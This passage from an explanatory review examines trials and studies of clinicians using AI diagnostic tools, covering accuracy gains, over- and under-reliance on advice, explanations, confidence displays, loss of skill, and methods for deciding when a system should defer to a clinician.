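The trial found no complementarity when physicians were compared with the model alone. Both groups of physicians scored slightly lower than the model, which averaged 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract, but the differences were not significant. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the physicians were as good as the model, because Everett and colleagues scored only 30 of the model's answers, five for each case, and set no non-inferiority margin for this comparison. They also had to assume that the first three of the model's seven suggested next steps were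 its best, because the model hadn't ranked them.

The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted the model. Some of their 6.8-point gain could therefore come from looking at the case twice. A second look can't explain the 9.9-point gain in the other group, where physicians answered only after seeing the model's analysis. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to the two groups, but in whole sessions of up to five rather than individually.

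Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to the new way of working, since the cases and scoring were the same and the model alone did about as well in both. This is plausible, but neither trial compared the two ways of working directly. The participants also differed in experience. In the 2024 trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the standard chatbot or the customised version would show whether the new way of working caused the improvement.

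The order of work also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. The model sometimes used the physician's answer even when told to ignore it. A second opinion that repeats the physician's ideas is less likely to correct them. A hospital could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

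### A trial in which only speed improved

A 2026 rheumatology trial found no gain in accuracy. Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), they randomly assigned half to use Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for medical use in the EU, and the other half to work as usual. Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports. The results are in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

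| | Usual methods | System alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 39.2% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| Average time per case | 206 seconds | not reported | 94 seconds |

Physicians who used the system made no better first choices than those who used usual methods, or than the system alone. Their lists of three contained the right answer more often than the control group's, but the difference of ten percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.291). They were only 1.6 points ahead of the system on this measure, far too little to be evidence of complementarity in a trial of this size.

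Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group had the right diagnosis in 22% of cases before they used the system and 33% afterwards, while the control group, using their usual methods, reached 35%. The system may therefore have helped about as much as the resources it replaced. Without the control group, the trial could have looked like a success. In the 70-physician trial, the group that answered first had already used conventional resources before consulting the model, so its gain was beyond what those resources had provided.

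If accuracy stays the same, saving 112 seconds per case would free about 37 minutes a day in a clinic that sees 20 such patients. However, the trial was not a non-inferiority test, and three cases are too few to show that accuracy would stay the same across a specialty. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used the system, although only a third of their diagnoses were correct. Knitza and colleagues suspected substantial over-reliance. If so, physicians saved some of the time by checking less.

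The rheumatology system was no more accurate than physicians using their usual methods, whereas the model in the other trial scored 12 to 15 points higher than they did. This difference may be the main reason only one trial found a gain. Both trials gave physicians a written summary that already contained the important facts, so neither shows how assistance works when a physician has to examine the patient and decide what to ask.

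### AI Consult in Nairobi

Researchers have tested a language model on a large scale in ordinary consultations at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, see most of the patients. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes so far and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open, and red means there is a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can still reject the advice.

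*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows the results for the main study period. The error rates in the last column are approximate and were calculated from the two columns before it.

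| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

This is augmentation by the panel's standard, though the panel still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with the tool. The study can't show complementarity, because GPT-4o never treated a patient alone. Its alerts give some idea of which errors it could detect. When the last alert about the diagnosis was red, the panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 35% when it was yellow and 21% when it was green. For the choice of tests, the panel found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the alert's colour,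 and the tool also helped least with this choice.

Having the tool wasn't enough to produce these gains. In the first month it reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as the control group, whose alerts the system recorded but didn't show. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group.

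All the results in the table are process measures, which concern what the clinician did and not what happened to the patient. The panel also saw only the written notes, so if a clinician listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the panel could have marked this as an error. A tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes would then improve the ratings without changing the care. This may help explain why the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the panel couldn't tell whether a clinician had failed to ask a question or just hadn't recorded the answer. Better notes are a less convincing explanation for why the panel also found fewer wrong medicines, because the clinic had to record prescriptions anyway.

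The ratings were also noisy, since pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. Such noise usually makes a real difference look smaller. The raters didn't know which visits involved the tool, but OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the panel, so an independent test would still be useful.

The evidence on patient outcomes was weaker. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than 60% of patients did not answer the call.

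### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A later trial made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the patients nor the staff who phoned them knew which group the patients were in.

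Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The direction of the result can change because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. In an invented example, a tool cuts failures from 1% to 0.8% at an easy clinic and from 4% to 3.2% at a hard one. If the AI group has 1,000 patients at the easy clinic and 3,000 at the hard one, and the control group has the reverse, the overall failure rates are 2.6% with the tool and 1.75% without it, so the tool looks harmful although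 it helped at both clinics. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, so the adjusted figure is probably the better guide. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The process measures again improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. For example, if 70% of plans were appropriate without the tool, this would raise the share to about 80%. But several outcomes that depended less on an overall judgement of the notes did not clearly improve, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these subgroups were small, and the interval for correct antibiotic use included both a substantial improvement and a substantial decline.

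Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. By their standard, better use of the alerts could have led to larger gains.

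The trial was also too small to detect a realistic effect. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In the earlier study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, which would lower the failure rate only from 2% to about 1.74% even if every failure resulted from such an error. Detecting that difference would require about 128,000 patients, according to a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a figure of about 139,000 in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

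Timing may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial began in the same network on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. In that study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, they would have kept what they had learned.

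Treatment errors were also far more common than measured harm. The first panel found errors in about half of all visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Other errors do harm that 14 days of follow-up won't capture. Untreated high blood pressure may take years to cause a stroke, and a needless antibiotic can contribute to resistance that harms someone else. The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe, but it recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions in total, too few to rule out rare harms.

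A more recent case at Penda shows how such a trial could miss a benefit. WEMU reports that a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his cold had cleared up and the defect had caused no trouble for two weeks, he would have counted as a treatment success.

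## How people accept and reject a system's advice

At Penda's clinics, clinicians left much of AI Consult's good advice unused. In the rheumatology trial, Knitza and colleagues suspected that physicians accepted too much of the system's advice. A hospital that tries to fix one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is how a person acts on a system's advice. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person mostly follows right advice and mostly rejects wrong advice. Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a system is accurate, and it doesn't always match behaviour. A radiologist may praise a system in a survey but keep to her own readings, or distrust it but approve its reports at the end of a long shift.

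To measure reliance, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the system. They can ask for each person's answer before showing the output, or compare people who see the output with a group that never does. Counting how often people agree with the system isn't enough, because a radiologist who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the system might have made that mistake without it.

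If people record an answer before they see the system's advice, researchers can measure how often those who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often those who were right switch to wrong advice. If a remedy raises or lowers both rates by similar amounts, it has changed how often people agree with the system without making them better at spotting its errors.

In the earlier example, a clinician is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and a system is right in 90%. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of those.

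| What the clinician does when they disagree | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of the advice, right or wrong | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Accepts 40% of the advice, right or wrong | 32 | 108 | 140 |
| Accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 32 | 36 | 68 |

Suppose a warning about automation bias, of the kind Article 14 might prompt, moves her from the first row to the second. Her over-reliance falls by a third, but she makes 20 more errors in total because most of the advice she now rejects is right. In the third row she follows wrong advice just as rarely as in the second, but makes fewer than half as many errors. To reach the third row, she needs a way to tell good advice from bad.

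### Radiologists who underused accurate predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists used predictions from CheXpert, a system that reads chest X-rays. The radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without CheXpert's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They gave a probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed X-ray reads that match two of this experiment's three designs, so their results are not independent evidence.

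CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the system's, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which CheXpert didn't have, did help, reducing the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the standard by 4%.

Although the radiologists did not improve on average, they did better when the system gave a condition a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure, but those who had been confident that the patient was healthy did worse. Someone who combined evidence perfectly would never do worse on average with more of it, since she could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the system's prediction with their own reading.

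They described each radiologist's final odds of disease with an equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(evidence from the system) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

The system's evidence is the factor by which its prediction alone should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to the system's evidence (*b* = 1) and to her own (*d* = 1), and would allow for any overlap between them. In the best-fitting equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the system's evidence far too little weight. They also made no allowance for overlap, although the system's prediction was based on the same X-ray.

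Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 50%, and the system puts it at 30%. On its own, the system's prediction would raise the odds from the average patient's 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.9. If the radiologist gives the prediction a weight of 0.26, the factor shrinks to 1.4, and she raises her estimate from 50% to 59%. But if the system usually gives well over 30% to ill patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In that case she has moved in the wrong direction, because she compared the prediction with the average patient's risk instead of with what she had already seen on the X-ray.

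The data fit this account. Seeing the system's output made radiologists less accurate in cases where the equation implied they would move in the wrong direction, and more accurate where it implied they would move in the right direction without going too far. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Underweighting limits the damage from double-counting. If the radiologist in the example had given the system full weight, she would have gone from 50% to 79%, so urging her to trust it more would have made this error worse. However, Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it depends on how well they could reconstruct what each radiologist saw in the image.

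Distrust doesn't seem to have caused the underweighting. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the system was inaccurate. Lack of effort doesn't seem to have caused it either, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Anchoring, or adjusting a first judgement too little when new evidence arrives, may also cause under-reliance, and it could have contributed to the knee MRI result. It can't fully explain why the radiologists in Agarwal's study failed to improve, because most of them could see the prediction from the start of each assisted case.

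Only 48% of the radiologists improved with the system's help, and a hospital that wanted to give it only to those who would benefit would struggle to identify them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of the same data by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. Weaker radiologists have more to gain from correct advice, but they may also find wrong advice harder to recognise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

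### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested over-reliance by giving radiologists some wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

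| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, who looked at the net effect of right and wrong advice together. The experiment included no ratings made without a suggestion, so each drop between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the share due to harm is unknown.

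Doctors make the same mistake with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

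Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among those who did.

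This trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be the benefit that the second group missed in three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below their baseline without AI. Wrong advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than no advice, although a system that is usually right could still help them overall.

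Researchers have seen over-reliance in ordinary care too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10%.

One recent trial in real care found no sign that doctors copied a language model's output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's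 output directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look just as similar if physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot. The comparison also can't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Rare errors and time pressure

The rarer a system's errors are, the longer it takes to find one. Suppose a clinician needs three minutes to check a recommendation properly. If half of the recommendations are wrong, she spends six minutes on average for each error she could find, compared with five hours if one in 100 is wrong. After weeks without finding an error, she may still open each image but look less carefully. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued from experience in aviation that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information.

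The experiments with planted errors can't show how well people catch rare errors. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the altered Pakistani set, so an attentive participant had a good chance of noticing a problem. Rare errors in a clinic may be harder to catch. On the other hand, the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have made the readers less vigilant more quickly than daily use would.

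Time pressure makes it harder to check a system's advice. The Pakistani trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the trial didn't measure their effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to a system when its output was harder to verify. If a hospital halves the time per case, a radiologist could also defer more, even if the images are no harder to read.

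### Explanations

If a system gives its reasons, a clinician might be able to spot the bad ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed the same 20 published cases. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

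| Format | GPT-4 correct | Gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

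The ranges in the last two columns cover cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it contained errors.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step diagnoses, 80% of the lists' first choices, and 30.6% of the plain diagnoses, which came with almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors therefore holds in comparison with the list, but not with the plain diagnosis. They suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses.

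The step-by-step format's advantage over the plain diagnosis probably has other sources. GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses more often, but mainly when the explanation contained mistakes (94.0%, against 81.2% for the plain format). If they had checked the reasoning closely, those mistakes should have made them more doubtful. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right, but not significantly better in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison excludes many cases in which help could have made a difference. The rates for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format.

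Other research on explanations is mixed. In the melanoma data that Khosravi and Huo analysed, clinicians scored slightly lower with explanations than with the AI's output alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent data in which explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation can be false, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

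Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, propose telling the clinician what the recommendation left out. Their method trains a language model to search a document, such as a radiology report, for findings that would improve a decision beyond what the recommendation already allows:

value of the findings = best achievable result with the recommendation and the findings − best achievable result with the recommendation alone

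The method assigns zero value to a finding that only repeats the recommendation. If an image-reading system's score already accounts for an enlarged heart, the method should ignore it and point to something the score misses, such as fluid around the lungs. This targets the double-counting that Agarwal and colleagues found. The researchers report that the extracted findings improved people's decisions in content moderation. For radiology, they only interviewed two doctors, so it is still unclear whether the method would help clinicians catch more errors.

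### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure could direct attention to the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Agarwal's radiologists saw CheXpert's probabilities, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models mostly gave confidence levels of 80% to 100% whether or not they were right.

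*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with better results. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

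This is the best evidence here that a remedy can improve the detection of errors, but it is indirect. Half of the recommendations contained errors, so a physician could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious of all of them. The overall score doesn't distinguish this from better judgement about each case. The trial also didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three other systems. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they could make many of the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

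### Judging first, training and feedback

Asking clinicians for their own answer before they see the system's output should protect them from adopting its mistakes without thinking, but it may also anchor them to their own mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, whether clinicians answered first or saw the output first made no clear difference to the overall score. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but suggestions that came after doctors had formed a hypothesis did little to improve it. These findings don't show that answering first makes people better at detecting errors.

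The evidence that training helps is also weak so far. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent large losses from faulty advice. The physicians might have done even worse without it, but the trial could not measure the course's effect because both groups had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had been trained. Agarwal's radiologists studied 50 example cases with the system's output, read about its accuracy and passed a comprehension test. They had also learned that the system used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent evidence.

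Feedback has more support, but only in combination with other changes. After Penda coached its clinicians and sped up the software, they acted on more of the advice and made fewer treatment errors, but nobody tested whether they became better at recognising bad alerts. Martin's finding suggests giving clinicians feedback on their own accuracy. For example, a hospital could tell a radiologist how many of her overrides last month were right. It could also list the wrong outputs she accepted, so that she doesn't simply overrule less. A randomised trial would have to test whether this feedback makes radiologists more selective.

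### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a system every day may also gradually get worse at the task itself, and then at catching the system's errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues describe. Experienced endoscopists at several centres had started to use AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

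The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Critics pointed out that the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. If high-risk patients have a detection rate of 36% and others 16%, for instance, a drop from 62% to 32% in the share of high-risk patients would produce the whole decline without any loss of skill. A change that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the decline. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, and a hurried inspection finds fewer growths.

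Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly in the study, which critics take as a sign that skill had not declined. This weakens the case that it did, but the study included only 19 endoscopists and could have missed a real decline. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI didn't increase detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

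In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still counted this one contested study as the main field evidence. The rest consists of small or correlational studies and a parallel with aviation. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An overseer needs similar skills when a system goes wrong. Evidence from older tools is more reassuring. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with calculators still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a diagnostic system can do most of the reasoning.

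A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to use AI routinely or not at all for several months, and then have everyone work without it on similar patients. Until someone runs one, a hospital could have its doctors do a random share of procedures without AI and track their detection rates in those procedures. If the AI helps, doctors would be somewhat less accurate without it, but the hospital would discover a decline in their unaided performance before the system failed.

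## Dividing cases between the system and the clinician

In many of the experiments, people were bad at judging how far to trust a system's advice. A hospital can avoid this problem by letting either the system or the clinician decide each case alone. Under deferral, a rule sends some cases to the system, whose output is final, and the rest to a clinician, who in the purest form never sees the system's output. The rule is hard to design because it must assign each case to the better decision-maker before anyone knows the right answer.

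### The rule and an example

The best rule is to assign each case to the system or the clinician, whichever has the lower expected harm from error. Expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the case goes to whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 700 easy and 300 hard. The system is wrong on 1% of the easy scans and 20% of the hard ones, and the clinician is wrong on 4% and 10%.

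| Who decides | Errors on easy scans | Errors on hard scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Clinician alone | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Split: system reads easy, clinician reads hard | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Split, but 100 hard scans go to the system by mistake | 7 | 40 | 47 |

Splitting the scans leads to 21 fewer errors than the clinician makes alone, and she reads 300 scans instead of 1,000. The split is more accurate than either the clinician or the system alone because each is better than the other on one kind of scan.

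The split can make fewer errors than the clinician alone even when many hard scans are misplaced. Each hard scan sent to the system by mistake adds a tenth of an error on average, so the rule would have to misplace 210 of the 300 hard scans before the clinician alone did as well. This assumes that the misplaced scans are no harder for the system than other hard scans. They may well be harder, because a tumour that the system misses completely can produce a low score that looks like a confident "normal". If the system is wrong on 40 of 100 misplaced scans and would be wrong on 20 of the other 200, its total on hard scans is still 60, but the split now makes 67 errors, the same as the system alone and nine more than the clinician alone. The benefit of the split therefore depends most on whether the rule sends the clinician the cases in which the system is confidently wrong.

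Who should get a case can depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If the system misses a cancer on 2% of a certain kind of scan and the clinician raises a false alarm on 6%, she makes three times as many errors. But if a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, her errors do less than a third as much total harm as the system's, and she should read these scans. The choice should also account for her time, since she has to read ten of the hard scans in the table to prevent one error that the system would have made.

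### How a system learns to defer

Older methods let a system abstain when it was unsure, with a fixed penalty for each case it passed on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that these methods ignore who receives the case. In their example, a system is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment and passes any patient who might have one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the system's uncertain answer. They therefore trained the system to minimise the combined errors of the system and the person, and called this "learning to defer". They proved that the older method is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

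The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge is biased against one group of defendants, a less biased system should pass fewer of that group's cases to that judge, even when it is unsure. Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, because data on real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. Letting the system defer to them made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

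Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the task between a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses who decides. When all errors cost the same, the best rejector defers exactly when

P(the expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right | *x*)

where *x* is the information the system has about the case. The expert may know more than *x*, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, but the rejector can't see which patient has the cast. It can only learn from past cases that experts tend to do better on patients whose recorded data look a certain way.

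Mozannar and Sontag show that it can be a mistake to apply the formula by training the most accurate classifier possible and comparing it with an estimate of how often the expert is right. If the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of case, training it for accuracy on all of them can make it less accurate on the cases it would keep after leaving the rest to the expert. In the 1,000-scan example, more training on easy scans might cut the system's errors there from seven to four but raise its errors on hard scans from 60 to 90. The system alone would then make 94 errors instead of 67, while the split would make 34 instead of 37. A hospital that chose between the two versions by overall accuracy would pick the wrong one for a split. The specialised version would, however, be a much worse substitute when no clinician was available.

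Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that finding the best pair of classifier and rejector is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind. They also showed that earlier training methods can miss a pair that makes no errors, even when a very simple one exists. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one for larger ones.

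Researchers at Google applied the idea to medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes CoDoC, which learns when to accept the output of an existing AI image reader and when to leave the case to the clinical workflow. In breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the British practice of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical and the mammograms as de-identified. The result therefore shows how the rule would have sorted stored cases, but not how radiologists would have read the ones left to them.

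### What deferral needs and how it fails

Each of these methods needs a record of the experts' decisions on cases whose true answers are known, which is hard to collect in breast screening. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with about six cancers per 1,000, sees about 30 cancers a year. If she misses six, the 95% interval for her miss rate runs from about 8% to 39%, and the hospital can hardly tell which kinds of tumour she misses. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of decisions needed by choosing which cases to show the expert. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people. Pooling gives more data, but the resulting rule suits the average radiologist and may send the wrong cases to a radiologist with unusual strengths.

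The system's confidence also has to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones on the hospital's own patients. Suppose a new scanner raises the system's error rate on easy scans from 1% to 5%, while its confidence stays high. The system then makes 35 errors on those scans, and the split makes 65 errors in total, more than the clinician would make alone. If the system only gave advice or needed a clinician's approval, a clinician looking at the images might notice the problem, but under deferral no clinician reads those scans.

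Clinicians' accuracy also changes, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who interpreted mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Most deferral methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. If the clinician in the example became tired and was wrong on 25% of the hard scans, dividing the scans would result in 82 errors, 15 more than using the system alone.

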